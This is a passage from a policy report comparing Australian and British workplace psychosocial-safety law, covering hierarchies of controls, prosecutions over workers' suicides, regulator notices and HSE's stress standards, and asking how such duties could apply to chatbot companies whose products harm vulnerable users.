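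Training comes last. The insurer should teach reviewers to use the new viewing settings and to recognise early signs of trauma in themselves, but it could not make a resilience course its main control while it could practicably limit what they watch. After the course, a reviewer would still see the same number of deaths. The course would help only if its methods worked for her and she managed to use them on a bad day, whereas the shorter clips protect her even if she forgets the training.

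An employer could argue that the limits on information, instruction and training do not apply to its counselling service, because counselling is none of these and Appendix C lists it among the other controls, as support after an incident. The employer would still breach the wider duty if it offered counselling but did nothing about the footage, because counselling usually begins after the exposure and often only when the worker asks for it. A law for chatbots would need to close this gap in the wording. Otherwise, a company might describe sending distressed users to a helpline as "support" and escape the limits on information.

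### How the model regulations and New South Wales differ

The older hierarchy of controls is in regulation 36 of the model regulations. If a business can't eliminate a risk, it must substitute something safer, isolate people from the hazard or use an engineering control such as a guard on a machine. If some risk remains, it adds administrative controls, such as procedures and training, and finally protective equipment. OHS Reps' *Hierarchy of Control* lists hazards the hierarchy is typically used for, including machinery, chemicals, noise and asbestos.

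The psychosocial risk rules added to the model regulations in 2022 left out this hierarchy. The NSW Government's *Work Health and Safety Amendment Regulation 2022* (2022), which put the model text into force in New South Wales, required businesses to follow the usual risk-management rules "other than clause 36". Businesses still had to eliminate or minimise psychosocial risks, but when choosing controls they only had to consider nine unranked matters, including work design and worker training.

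If the regulations set a hierarchy of controls, an employer has to show why it chose a weaker control, such as training, over a stronger one, according to Piper Alderman's *Updates to psychosocial regulations in Australia*. Without a hierarchy, an inspector can still argue that the employer should have done more, but has to base that argument on the general duty.

Most governments have since rejected the exclusion. Mondaq's *New WHS rules in Queensland to minimise psychological injury at work* reports that Queensland never adopted it, and the Australian Government's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Managing Psychosocial Risk and Other Measures) Regulations* (2023) omit it too. New South Wales dropped it on 22 August 2025, when section 55C of its new regulation began to require the hierarchy. Norton Rose Fulbright's *NSW work health and safety law update* lists the Australian Capital Territory,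 the Northern Territory and South Australia among the jurisdictions that already required the hierarchy.

| | Original model regulations | New South Wales since August 2025 | Victoria since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Eliminate the risk if reasonably practicable | The same | The same |
| If that is not practicable | Minimise the risk, with no ranking of controls | Substitution, isolation or engineering, then administrative controls, then protective equipment | Change the work, plant, systems, design or environment, using the most effective measures first |
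| Place of training | One of nine matters to consider | Near the bottom, as an administrative control | Alone only if no other change is practicable, and never the main control in a combination |

### Does a hierarchy built for machines suit the mind?

The 2022 New South Wales regulation gives no reason for leaving the hierarchy out. Its explanatory note refers only to the national amendments. The arguments come instead from regulators, unions and safety professionals, and supporters of a hierarchy mostly argue that psychosocial and physical hazards should be treated equally. NT WorkSafe's *Further amendment to new psychosocial regulations* presents the Northern Territory's change as a way to manage all workplace hazards alike. ACTU (2026) told the national review of the model laws that the model regulations give workers less protection from psychosocial hazards than from physical ones.

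According to Victoria's impact statement, the state's older regulations set out a process for managing noise and heavy lifting but not psychosocial hazards, so employers could conclude that mental health mattered less. Employers who are unsure what to do may also choose whatever is easiest to buy. The statement's cost model assumed that employers would respond to the new rules by training all their staff, so it gives little idea of what redesigning jobs would cost. McCartney and Knowles (2025), in *Work Health and Safety Regulation 2025 (NSW)*, tell employers that policies and employee assistance programmes, which usually offer counselling, no longer satisfy the New South Wales rule.

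The best argument against the hierarchy is that its categories don't fit psychosocial hazards. A physical guard can't protect workers from an unfair manager, and isolation, which protects a worker from a saw, is itself a psychosocial hazard. Administrative controls are the most troublesome category. The model regulations define them as methods of work, processes or procedures that reduce risk. A limit on fatal crash files could easily count as one, which would rank it as low as a resilience course, even though the limit is far more likely to protect the reviewers.

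A note on the new regulation in SafeWork NSW's *Code of Practice* (2021) avoids this result by treating redesigned work and flexible hours as higher-order controls, which a business must try before training or coping strategies. The regulator's reading is sensible, but a defendant could challenge it. Victoria's regulations address the problem by expressly ranking work design and systems of work above training.

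Another objection is that too little is known about what works. The impact statement rejected detailed rules for each psychosocial hazard because the evidence was still changing and industries differed. It cited a warning from the Black Dog Institute, a mental health research body, that prescribing specific controls could encourage unhelpful or unproven ones. This is a good reason not to require a particular measure, such as a wellbeing app, in every office. It is a weaker objection to Victoria's order of controls, which lets employers choose the change that suits them.

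The order is based on the assumption that changing the work usually protects people better than training them. That is easy to accept for crash footage, because people who see less of it have less to recover from. It is less obvious for a dispute between two colleagues, where teaching their manager to mediate might help more than changing anyone's roster. The code seems to allow for this by listing leadership training as a change to the management of work, but an employer could then relabel other training the same way.

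Enforcement is a problem under any of these versions. In an undated submission, the Safety Institute of Australia, a professional body, argued that laws built around a process are very hard to enforce. Inspectors often lack the time and expertise to judge whether a control is adequate, so they may check only that some system exists, and an employer with a well-kept risk register could pass even if a job is badly designed.

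Victoria dropped some measures that might have helped. WorkSafe had considered making every employer formally assess all psychosocial risks, but abandoned the idea because of the cost and because paperwork might delay controls already known to be effective. The 2022 proposal would also have required written prevention plans for five hazards, including bullying and exposure to trauma. Employers with more than 50 staff would have sent WorkSafe anonymised data every six months on complaints of bullying, sexual harassment and violence. The final regulations included neither requirement, according to Park (2025), in *Victoria*.

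### Consultation and the events that trigger a review

Victorian employers must consult their employees, so far as is reasonably practicable, when they decide how to control a risk and when they review the result. They must also consult any health and safety representative the employees have elected. For example, the insurer's managers may believe that the muted clips have solved the problem, while the reviewers know that a weekly target makes everyone skip the warning flags.

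Regulation 16 also requires the employer to review its controls, and revise them if they are inadequate. WorkSafe Victoria's *Part 3* sets out six triggers:

- the employer plans a change that is likely to alter psychosocial risks;
- it receives new information about a hazard;
- an employee, or someone acting for them, reports a psychological injury or a hazard;
- a death or other incident that the employer must report to WorkSafe involves a psychosocial hazard;
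- the controls are inadequate for any other reason;
- a health and safety representative asks for a review.

The insurer would have to review its controls before switching to new video software, or if a reviewer's husband rang to say she had stopped sleeping. It would not always have to change them. In one of the code's examples, an employer reviews its controls after a bullying complaint, finds them adequate and keeps them.

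A representative's powers mean that the employer can't treat consultation as optional. She can ask for a review if she reasonably believes that one of the other triggers has occurred or that the employer reviewed its controls badly. She can also issue a provisional improvement notice, which directs the employer to fix a breach, and WorkSafe Victoria allows her to cite the code in the notice.

### Who could represent a chatbot's users?

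Five of the six triggers would work well for a company that offers a chatbot. A model update is a planned change, and a parent's email is a report on someone's behalf. A large company could not review thousands of complaints separately, but under the code, employers who receive frequent reports can already group similar ones and examine them at regular meetings, to which they invite the representatives.

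The sixth trigger requires a representative, and users don't have one. Victoria's code suggests that talking to customers may be useful in some cases, but only as a source of ideas about protecting employees.

A company could recruit a panel of users or hold an election. But two people whose chatbot has encouraged the same delusion will probably never meet to compare experiences, as colleagues can. The users at greatest risk are also unlikely to volunteer, because someone in a suicidal crisis has more urgent concerns and someone who trusts only the chatbot may see no problem to report.

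An election might even produce a representative who opposes safety measures. Many companion chatbot users want longer and more intimate conversations, and they could easily outvote the minority those conversations harm. Their wishes deserve some weight, but a representative who needed their votes would find it hard to argue for limits on use.

Mental health charities and groups of bereaved parents could speak for users who can't speak for themselves. Their main weakness would be a lack of information. A workplace representative has reasonable grounds to demand a review because she sees what happens at work. A charity would hear only from the people who contacted it, and it couldn't tell whether ten similar stories were a coincidence or part of a much larger problem.

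Expert advisers inside the company could see far more, but the company would choose them and could ignore them. A regulator could demand the same information and act on it, but it would have to both make and judge complaints, and it would still need someone to tell it where to look.

The best substitute is probably an independent charity with legal powers. Britain has a partial precedent in the Enterprise Act 2002, which lets approved consumer groups make a "super-complaint" about a market and gives the competition regulator 90 days to respond. An approved mental health charity could have a similar right to demand a review of a chatbot's controls. It would need access to complaint figures and safety test results, or it would rarely know when to use that right. A user panel could work alongside the charity, mainly to explain how a proposed restriction would feel to the people affected.

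Without a representative, the company alone decides whether a complaint is new information and whether its controls are good enough. It could do this honestly and still be wrong, because a contented user and a dependent one may have very similar usage figures. Reporting also matters more without a representative. Victoria could drop its six-monthly reports with less risk, because employees and their representatives can still see what happens at work and call an inspector. Each chatbot user sees only their own conversations, so a law that copied Victoria's order of controls to protect them should also require the reports that Victoria dropped.

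## Australian enforcement: a court service, the air force and a university

Australian regulators were acting on psychological harm at work before Victoria's new regulations began. Magistrates convicted Court Services Victoria in 2023 and the Department of Defence in 2025, both for breaching the general duty to keep workers safe. In September 2025 SafeWork NSW stopped a university's redundancy process the day before it was due to start. These cases give some idea of how well a safety regulator can deal with harm that comes through words, pressure and neglect, but all three concerned workers, so they don't settle whether the law protects a chatbot's users.

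### A toxic workplace at the Coroners Court

Staff at the Coroners Court of Victoria, which investigates unexpected deaths, deal with traumatic material. From at least December 2015 to September 2018, they also had heavy workloads, conflicting roles and poor working relationships. WorkSafe Victoria's *Court body fined almost $380,000 for deadly work culture* (2023) describes many complaints from those years, including allegations of bullying, verbal abuse, intimidation and invasions of privacy. Several workers took leave after reporting anxiety, post-traumatic stress or fear, and some never came back.

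One of them was Jessica Wilby, the court's principal in-house solicitor. She told friends and family that she had two people's workload and worried that taking leave would hurt her reputation, according to *Worksafe's watchful eye* (2023), an account of the case by the law firm Gilchrist Connell. During three months of leave she was diagnosed with work-related major depressive disorder. She took her own life in September 2018.

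Her employer, Court Services Victoria, pleaded guilty to one charge of failing to provide and maintain a safe workplace. It admitted that it had no adequate process for identifying psychological risks and had not adequately assessed them. A staff survey in 2015 and internal emails had already revealed a toxic workplace. In October 2023 a magistrate fined Court Services Victoria A$379,157 and ordered it to pay A$13,863 in costs. Gilchrist Connell calls the fine the maximum penalty, probably meaning the most a magistrate could impose rather than the maximum for the offence.

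Court Services Victoria's *Response to the Worksafe Sentence* (2023) lists several changes the organisation had made by then. It had appointed a director of health, safety and wellbeing and someone to lead its work on vicarious trauma, the distress people can develop from exposure to other people's suffering. It had also introduced peer support, mental health first aid training and technology that helps identify heavy workloads and exposure to difficult material. The technology comes closest to changing the work itself, but it helps only if managers share out the files differently. The statement gives no figures on whether staff are better off.

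### Four work plans in six months

On 28 July 2020 a 34-year-old air force technician took his own life while on duty at the Williamtown base near Newcastle, New South Wales. Over six months his supervisors had put him on four "Work Plans", a tool for managing poor performance. He showed increasing signs of distress, but his supervisors never referred him for support, placed him on leave or did anything else to relieve the pressure, according to Comcare's *Defence convicted after RAAF worker's death* (2025).

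Federal prosecutors filed three charges against Defence in August 2022. Comcare's *Defence charged over death of RAAF member* (2022) sets out the alleged failures, which concerned systems of work, training and information. The maximum fines totalled A$2.5 million. Defence eventually pleaded guilty to one of the less serious offences, admitting that it had not given supervisors the training they needed to use Work Plans safely. In December 2025 a magistrate fined it A$188,000, a little over a third of the maximum for that offence. He also made an adverse publicity order, which can require an offender to publicise its offence and penalty.

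This was the first conviction of a federal employer for failing to manage psychosocial risks. Comcare mentions no changes to the Work Plan procedure since the death, but federal regulations have set out how employers must manage psychosocial hazards since April 2023. The general duty was enough to convict Defence without those rules, and to convict Court Services Victoria without the 2025 regulations. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to protect people using companion apps at home, because the general duty may be the only one that could cover them.

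The conviction is based on a lack of training, and Victoria's regulations treat training as a last resort. But the missing training was for the supervisors, who could have suspended the plans, not for the technician who had to endure them. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is changing how the model responds, not teaching users to cope with its replies.

Defence's own documents were also evidence against it. Comcare's chief executive said that the risks were "obvious and known to Defence through existing policies and guidelines". A written policy on suicidal users would likewise prove that a chatbot's deployer knew about the risk. Some companies might respond by writing less down, but this wouldn't protect them if they ought to have known about the risk anyway.

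### A redundancy process stopped overnight

On 2 September 2025, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) invited about 800 staff to meetings the next day to discuss the possible loss of 150 academic jobs. It planned to release the full proposal a day later. *Recent developments in work health and safety law* (Betzien, Gillman and Gamlin, 2025) describes the cuts as part of a plan to raise the university's surplus to A$94 million by 2029.

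SafeWork NSW issued a prohibition notice the same day. The regulator ordered the university to cancel the meetings, according to *'Irreconcilable' pressures as watchdog derails UTS restructure* in Times Higher Education. It acted after an anonymous complaint that the restructure could harm staff psychologically and that the consultation was deficient, according to Pillay's *SafeWork NSW and the High Court are reshaping redundancy*.

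To issue the notice, the inspector needed only a reasonable belief that something happening, or about to happen, at a workplace involved a serious risk to health or safety from imminent exposure to a hazard. The inspector did not have to prove that UTS had broken the law. The notice cited a "serious and imminent risk of psychological harm". UTS had to consult staff properly and manage the psychosocial risks of announcing the proposal before it could go ahead.

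UTS agreed to allow more time for consultation and to change its communications, and SafeWork NSW lifted the notice shortly afterwards, as Pinsent Masons' *NSW safety regulator halts redundancy process because of psychosocial safety* explains. UTS was not fined. It released its proposal later that month and has since begun to carry out its plan. UTS's *Implementation of academic change plan* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, found that the university had met its obligations to consult staff. UTS had changed its process after receiving the notice, so this finding doesn't show that the notice was a mistake.

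The UTS case is the most relevant of the three to the distress users feel when a companion changes or disappears. A deployer that gave one day's notice before deleting all its users' companions would be acting much like UTS. A regulator with similar powers could demand more notice and better support without deciding whether the company may close the service.

The power could also be misused. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, warns that unions may use psychological safety as a weapon in industrial disputes. Users who wanted to keep a favourite model could similarly present every change to it as a hazard. The regulator would have to distinguish a badly managed change from an unpopular one, which is difficult when both draw thousands of angry messages.

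### What the prosecutor must prove

Each of the two prosecutions involved a worker who had died, but neither prosecutor had to prove that the employer caused the death. The Sentencing Advisory Council's *Sentencing Occupational Health and Safety Offences in Victoria* (2024) explains that lawyers sometimes call such offences "risk-based". An employer can commit one even if nobody is hurt. The prosecutor must prove that the employer owed a duty to keep someone safe, that there was a risk to health and that the employer failed to take a reasonably practicable step to reduce that risk.

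The charge against Court Services Victoria covered almost three years of risk to staff at the Coroners Court and did not specifically relate to Wilby's death.

Workers' compensation is almost the reverse. In *Psychosocial safety at work not a 'soft issue'*, the journalist Cat Woods (2026) quotes the lawyer Linda Mackinlay as saying that a claimant in New South Wales must prove a recognised injury and that work was a substantial or main contributing factor, but not that the employer did anything wrong. A family suing over a chatbot death would usually have to prove both fault and causation.

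The difference matters because a person in crisis usually has more than one problem. Suppose a man has lost his job, stopped taking his medication and fallen out with his brother. He also talks every night to a chatbot, which agrees that nobody would miss him. If he dies, a civil claim could fail because nobody can say with confidence what would have happened without the chatbot. A prosecutor relying on a risk-based duty wouldn't have to settle that question, but would have to show that such replies put users at risk and that the company had a practicable way to prevent them but didn't use it.

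The man's other problems might even help the prosecution. Comcare's investigation found that Defence knew the technician was not coping and had personal issues, and the regulator treated this as a reason for Defence to do more rather than an excuse. Similarly, a chatbot company that can see a user is isolated and desperate has more reason to be careful.

A prosecutor could also base the charge on a faulty product instead of a single victim. The Coroners Court charge covered a group of people over a period, so a similar charge could cover everyone who used a particular version of a chatbot while it was available. Test conversations and samples of real ones could show how often that version gave dangerous replies.

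The more serious offence of exposing someone to a risk of death or serious injury requires a link between the failure and the danger, unlike the lesser offence that Defence admitted in the technician's case. Prosecutors evidently think they can sometimes prove this link for psychological risks. In April 2024 they charged Defence over a member of the armed forces at a Queensland army base. Comcare's *Charges over psychosocial risks to ADF member* (2024) says the alleged failures exposed the member to a risk of death or serious injury, including self-harm or suicide.

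Both convictions followed guilty pleas, so they are weaker precedents than they might appear. Neither employer made the prosecution prove at a contested trial which precautions were reasonably practicable. A chatbot company might well do so, especially if a conviction would help families suing it.

Victorian case law gives a death little weight in sentencing, but the Sentencing Advisory Council found that fines are still almost always significantly higher when someone has died. Bereaved families may have no part in the hearing, because in Victoria only someone harmed as a "direct result" of the offence can make a victim impact statement. AAP's *Silenced workplace victims to reclaim sentencing voices* reports that this link is often difficult to establish. A chatbot company could therefore be guilty of endangering a child while the child's parents had no right to address the court. The Council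 has recommended letting more people make statements.

### Days for a notice, years for a conviction

| | Court Services Victoria | Department of Defence | UTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm or threatened harm | Risk from December 2015, death in September 2018 | Death in July 2020 | Meetings planned for 3 September 2025 |
| First formal action | Charge in 2021 | Charges in August 2022 | Prohibition notice on 2 September 2025 |
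| Outcome | Conviction in October 2023 | Conviction in December 2025 | Notice lifted later in September 2025 |
| Time from harm to outcome | About five years after the death | About five years and five months | Less than a month from the planned meetings |

Prosecutions over physical injuries can also be slow. SafeWork NSW describes a case in which metal debris seriously injured a worker in February 2022 and the company was convicted in October 2025. Prosecutors in New South Wales generally have two years to begin a case after the regulator first learns of an incident. Betzien and colleagues explain that courts there can now allow more time in the interests of justice.

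Over five years, a chatbot company would probably have replaced the model several times, so the conviction would punish it for a product that no longer existed. The conviction could still deter other companies and give the public an account of what went wrong, but it would not protect people using the product in the meantime. Their protection would have to come mostly from notices.

Notices can also be slow if the recipient challenges them. In April 2023 the New South Wales Department of Education told an employee that she was under investigation for misconduct, and she attempted suicide after returning home. The department did not send her the detailed allegations until July. In February 2024 an inspector issued the department two improvement notices, according to Hamilton Locke's *Psychosocial improvement notices upheld against employer's disciplinary investigation system*. The department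 contested them, and the state's Industrial Relations Commission upheld them only in 2026, according to Bartier Perry's *Coming for HR*. A chatbot law should therefore specify whether a notice stays in force during a challenge, because otherwise a company could keep offering a dangerous feature for two years while it contested the notice.

A prohibition notice that switched off a companion chatbot overnight could distress users who depend on it. Ordering the company to restore an earlier version or disable one feature would often be safer. The remedy at UTS similarly changed how the process happened rather than cancelling it for good.

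### How often regulators act

SafeWork NSW received 7,570 requests for service in the second half of 2025, and 1,476 of them, about one in five, concerned psychosocial harm (SafeWork NSW, 2026). In the same six months it completed 79 investigations into serious incidents of all kinds, and 52 matters went to prosecution. Its summary doesn't show how many of those were psychosocial.

Victoria's figures suggest that very few workplace safety cases concern psychological harm. WorkSafe Victoria's *Employers cop $13.3 million for safety breaches in 2024* (2025) reports that the regulator prosecuted five employers over violence, bullying or harassment in 2024. In 2025, Victorian courts fined four duty holders for failing to protect workers from psychological harm. Safety Solutions' *Victoria in 2025* counts a total of 137 prosecutions and enforceable undertakings in the state that year. An enforceable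 undertaking is a binding promise to improve safety, made in place of a prosecution.

Compliance notices are much more common than prosecutions or undertakings. The Premier of Victoria's *Workplace Prosecutions Hit Successful Milestone* reports 57,600 inspections and almost 16,300 compliance notices in 12 months. That is roughly 120 notices for every prosecution or undertaking in 2025. The total covers every kind of hazard, so it doesn't show how often inspectors use notices for psychosocial ones.

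Compensation claims give a better idea of how much harm there is. Workers across Australia made 17,600 serious claims for mental health conditions in 2023–24, according to a Safe Work Australia figure cited in *Psychosocial Safety Surveys Are a Legal Obligation Under Australian WHS Law* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Sentrient. The largest groups involved bullying and harassment (27.5%), work pressure (25.2%) and violence (16.4%), according to Gadens' *Psychosocial hazards in the workplace*. A claim doesn't mean that the employer broke the law, so one would expect far fewer prosecutions than claims. Even so, an employer whose working conditions make someone ill is unlikely to be prosecuted.

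Employers that are taken to court may not pay much. Across all hazards, the average penalty in 2025 was A$147,985, the highest on record, and there were 308 prosecutions, according to Safety Solutions' *WHS prosecutions decline but average financial penalty reaches record high* (2026). Reviews over about 30 years have found that fines are too low to change how companies behave. The Sentencing Advisory Council also found that 27% of offenders sentenced in Victoria between early 2017 and mid-2021 had paid nothing, partly because some companies were in liquidation or heading for it.

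Inspectors have made similar complaints. The Centre for Work Health and Safety's *WHS Radar report* (2023) drew on a survey of 223 inspectors across Australia, several of whom said that on-the-spot fines were too small and businesses could easily absorb them. One inspector said they could issue a fine for driving a forklift without a licence but not for driving it without a seatbelt. The report also records complaints that psychosocial enforcement was "random and inconsistent", and one respondent wrote that nobody knew what best practice was. Respondents chose whether to comment, so the comments don't show how many inspectors agree.

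The lawyers Spain, Gavan and Kolovos write that the Sentencing Advisory Council's final report, published in February 2025, recommended a fivefold increase in the top fine. The Victorian government had not formally responded by August 2026, according to OHS Reps' *Sentencing Act Review & WorkSafe Undertaking Policy Create Hope for Safety Advocates*.

More frequent checks may matter more than higher fines. The Council's 2024 paper cites research that harsher punishment deters relatively little, and that people respond more to their perceived chance of getting caught. That research is mostly about individual offenders, and a company's lawyers may weigh the risks more carefully than they do. But a regulator that tested every popular chatbot each month could plausibly do more good than one that could impose enormous fines but rarely checked.

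### What a chatbot regulator would have to work with

Workplace inspectors can visit a site, watch what happens and question the people there. They would learn little about users' conversations by visiting a chatbot company's office, but the regulator could test the chatbot directly. It could run the same conversation a thousand times and count the dangerous replies, which isn't possible with a bullying manager's meetings. To investigate a past death, the regulator would need the version in use at the time, so companies would have to keep old versions and records of their settings.

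Witnesses would be harder to find in a chatbot case. At the Coroners Court, many people experienced and complained about the same workplace. A conversation with a chatbot usually has one human participant, who may have died or may still believe the delusion. The most useful witnesses would probably be employees who know which tests the company ran and which warnings its managers ignored. They would need a safe way to come forward, such as an anonymous complaint like the one about UTS. Users could not make such a complaint in time, because they usually learn about an update only when it arrives.

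The evidence about the conversations could be much better than in a workplace case. The case against Court Services Victoria drew on a survey, emails and complaints about events years earlier. A chatbot company may have every message and the time it was sent. A prosecutor could use these logs to count how often a user mentioned suicide, see how the chatbot replied each time and check whether it gave other users similar replies. The logs would not record what else was happening in the user's life, but that matters less when the prosecutor doesn't have to prove what caused a user's death.

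But the company would control those logs and may already have deleted them under its ordinary privacy rules. A regulator would need the power to order a company to preserve them within days of a complaint. Its access to the logs would also need strict limits, since investigating one death could mean searching other people's most private conversations. Samples with names removed would often be enough to show a pattern.

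The law was also unusually easy to enforce against the defendants in these three cases. All were Australian public bodies, which had little prospect of escaping an Australian regulator and good political reasons to cooperate. Two pleaded guilty, and the third negotiated soon after receiving its notice. A foreign company with no Australian office or staff could ignore a notice. A regulator would need some power over the company's Australian business, such as its access to customers, for a notice to protect anyone within days.

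## Britain's work-stress standards: has the duty reduced harm?

Britain has relied on a general duty and voluntary guidance for more than 20 years, and has done very little of the enforcement that Australian regulators have begun to attempt. Nobody can show that this has reduced harm. The number of workers who report stress, depression or anxiety caused or made worse by work has risen by about 80% in ten years, although the increase doesn't prove that the duty failed. Evidence about what employers do is more useful, and it suggests that many either never assess the risk or write a policy and then ignore it.

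### Six standards and a questionnaire

The duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 and a set of 1999 regulations on managing safety, as HSE's *Stress Awareness Week 2025* (2025) explains. HSE is the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Neither law lists psychosocial hazards, so HSE wrote guidance called the Management Standards. It put a first draft on its website in 2003, along with tools for assessing stress, according to Brightmine's *Standards for stress*, and introduced the standards in 2004. HSE's *What are the Management Standards?* sets out six areas of work design that can damage health if employers manage them badly:

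- **demands**, such as workload, work patterns and the work environment;
- **control**, or how much say people have in the way they do their work;
- **support** from the organisation, managers and colleagues;
- **relationships**, including how the employer prevents conflict and deals with unacceptable behaviour;
- **role**, meaning whether people understand their job and are free of conflicting responsibilities;
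- **change**, and how the employer manages and communicates it.

Each area has a target. The target for demands is that employees "indicate that they are able to cope" and that there is a local system for responding to individual concerns, according to the University of Oxford's *The HSE management standards*. The guidance then describes a workplace that meets the target. For example, people's skills match their jobs, and they can do the work within their agreed hours.

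An employer can measure its performance with HSE's indicator questionnaire. Staff respond to 35 statements about matters such as deadlines, breaks and help from colleagues. The employer averages the answers for each area and compares the averages with benchmark scores. A poor score shows which area may have a problem but not the cause, so the employer should then discuss the results with staff, usually in focus groups. They should agree on a plan, and the employer should later check whether it worked.

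Suppose a hospital's ward clerks score badly on the role standard, and in a focus group they say that two managers give them contradictory instructions. The hospital could solve this by putting one manager in charge, whereas a course on coping with stress would leave the contradiction in place. The method depends on the employer asking staff what is wrong, listening to their answers and paying for the solution, and the standards themselves don't require it to do any of these.

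### Few notices, and no count of them

HSE acted on stress before the standards were final. In August 2003 West Dorset Hospitals NHS Trust became the first employer to receive an improvement notice for work-related stress. The trust had no policy on such stress and had not assessed what might cause it, according to Public Finance's *NHS trust in trouble over staff stress* (2003). A former employee had complained about bullying and long hours, according to Personnel Today's *Trust welcomes chance to address stress issues* (2003). The trust had until 15 December to assess stress among its 1,100 staff and start reducing it. If it failed, it faced court action and fines, according to The Independent's *NHS trust becomes first employer to be given official stress warning*.

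Universities, which have featured in several of the known cases since then, received very few such notices. In 2021 HSE served one on the University of East London (UEL), apparently only the second in higher education after Liverpool Hope University's in 2009, according to Times Higher Education's *UEL breached health and safety law over work-related stress* (2021). UEL appealed, and HSE downgraded the notice to a notification of contravention, a less serious step.

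The University of Birmingham received a notice of contravention on 11 December 2025. *HSE Confirms Material Breaches at U. of Birmingham Following Union Safety Concerns* (Birmingham UCU, 2025), by the local branch of the lecturers' union, says the university had to submit an action plan by 28 January and finish the work by 30 September 2026. It also had to repay the cost of the inspection. Eadie, who trains workplace mental health first aiders, reports in *The system knows what to do. It just won't do it* (2026) that some law firms called this one of the first high-profile enforcement actions on workplace stress in the UK. Eadie traces the case back to July 2022, when the union first raised workloads with management, more than four years before the deadline for finishing the work. In Sydney, by contrast, SafeWork NSW stopped a university's redundancy meetings the day before they were due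 to start.

HSE's criteria help explain why cases are rare. Under its *Investigating potential issues of work-related stress*, HSE considers investigating only if several employees are affected and there is evidence of a wider organisational failing. Someone must already have raised the problem with the employer and given it time to respond. HSE refers complaints of bullying to Acas, the employment conciliation service, so today it would probably send part of the West Dorset complaint there. It also does not investigate if another regulator is better placed to do so. Even if section 3 of the 1974 Act covers a chatbot's users, HSE could therefore leave their complaints to Ofcom, which enforces Britain's online safety law.

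These limits are understandable because HSE has many other hazards to police. Stress is common, and inspectors could spend all their time on individual disputes. But the criteria mean that HSE usually intervenes after several people are unwell, although the duty is supposed to prevent harm.

It isn't clear how often HSE has enforced the duty. In August 2026 a campaign group asked how many notices it had issued over stress since introducing the standards, how many employers it had prosecuted and how many proactive inspections had targeted stress in the past five years. HSE replied 85 days later that it did not hold the information "in the required format", according to Scottish Hazards' *Work-related stress* (2026). Its records system can't easily pick out stress cases, partly because no legislation deals specifically with stress and partly because inspection records don't rate it as a separate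 topic. The general duty may be broad enough to cover stress, but relying on such a broad duty has made enforcement hard to count.

HSE may be becoming more active. In spring 2026 it published guidance on what its inspectors look for, including sickness absence and occupational health data, and what managers, employees and unions tell them. Make Difference's *A turning point for workplace stress* quotes specialists who welcome the clarity, but one of them, a psychologist who used to work at HSE, doubts that the regulator has enough resources.

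### Suicides that employers don't have to report

British employers must report many workplace injuries and deaths to HSE, but not suicides. A coroner can refer a case if there is "an ongoing risk to others", according to an HSE statement in British Safety Council's *Teaching union calls for HSE to include suicides in work-related deaths figures*. Pinsent Masons notes that HSE may also investigate in "appropriate cases". HSE says suicides usually have complex causes, which makes a unique link with work difficult to identify.

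That is a good reason to be careful about blaming an employer, but reports are still worth collecting because an investigator can look into the cause afterwards. In an open letter to HSE in June, Waters, Flynn and Monaghan (2026) described a system abroad in which the authorities can investigate the risks at work after a suicide without employers having to make an expert judgement about its cause. They accused HSE of refusing to change its guidelines despite "clear and extensive evidence".

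Nobody collects figures on work-related suicides, according to the University of Leeds' *Work-related suicides are uncounted*. In August 2026 a Labour MP asked the government what information it held on work-related suicides and attempted suicides over the past five years. The minister's reply, in UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), mentions suicide prevention strategies and HSE's work on stress but gives no number. HSE has consulted on reforming its reporting rules, and DLA Piper's *HSE consultation on RIDDOR reform* describes proposals to clarify terms such as "work-related" and "injury". Clearer definitions would help employers, but they wouldn't reveal a pattern of suicides unless the rules also required someone to report them.

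### What the official figures can show

Britain's figures for stress itself come from the Labour Force Survey, a large household survey in which people say whether they have a condition that they think their work caused or made worse. A doctor doesn't have to confirm it. HSE's *Work-related stress, anxiety or depression statistics in Great Britain, 2020* (2020) acknowledges that stress is difficult to measure "by its very nature".

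The rate of work-related stress hardly changed for more than a decade up to 2015/16, according to HSE findings in The Open University's *Work can be a cause for stress, anxiety and depression*. It then rose sharply, with large swings from year to year. The Psychologist reports a lower figure for 2023/24, and Ingham (2026), in *Workplace injuries and ill health cost Great Britain £24.6bn a year*, reports another fall in the latest year.

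| Year | Workers reporting work-related stress, depression or anxiety | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2015/16 | 488,000 | The Open University |
| 2019/20 | 828,000 | HSE |
| 2022/23 | 875,000 | HSE |
| 2023/24 | 776,000 | The Psychologist |
| 2024/25 | 964,000 | HSE |
| 2025/26 | 891,000 | Ingham |

The rate of work-related stress rose from 1,510 per 100,000 workers in 2015/16 to 2,770 in 2024/25, so a bigger workforce doesn't explain the rise. Employee Benefits describes the 2024/25 figure as significantly higher than the year before. The standards did not prevent this increase, but stress might have risen even faster without the duty. Almost every British employer has been under the same duty throughout, so there is no comparable group of British workers without it.

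People may also have become more willing to say that they are depressed or anxious, and to connect it with their jobs. An employer that takes the standards seriously might add to this by asking staff about stress and encouraging them to report it. Up to 2019/20, the rate of stress rose while working days lost per worker showed no clear trend, which is consistent with more reporting of milder cases. That can't be the whole explanation, because by 2024/25 days lost per worker were above their pre-pandemic level, according to HSE.

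The yearly swings are another reason for caution. The total rose by 24% in 2024/25 and fell by 8% the following year, but employers are unlikely to have become so much worse at managing stress and then partly recovered. The survey has also shrunk, according to The Psychologist, from around 33,000 households a quarter in 2020 to about 23,000, which makes its estimates less precise. The latest fall is no more proof that HSE's recent activity is working than the increase is proof that the duty failed.

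### More paperwork, but better health?

A duty could change what employers write down without changing how anyone works. Britain has some evidence on whether employers' paperwork has changed, but very little on whether working practices have.

Many employers seem not to have even assessed the risks of stress. In a Trades Union Congress survey, two thirds of union safety representatives said they knew of no stress risk assessment at their workplace, and 43% said their employer had not consulted them at all on its risk assessments (FM Business Daily, *TUC record levels of work related stress in Britains workplaces*, 2026). The TUC campaigns on work stress, and a representative might not know about an assessment that managers did quietly. But an assessment that the safety representative has never heard of is unlikely to have involved the staff much.

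Birmingham shows that an employer can have the documents and still not control the risk. The university had a stress policy, guidance on working hours, stress training for managers and a counselling scheme. According to Eadie, HSE's inspector found that the university wasn't following the policy, that actual working hours didn't match the guidance and that nobody tracked which managers had done the training. The university had looked at sickness absence, occupational health referrals and use of the counselling scheme, and concluded that stress was not a significant problem. It had not compared these with what staff were saying in their own departments. HSE needed a four-day inspection and 24 focus groups to establish this.

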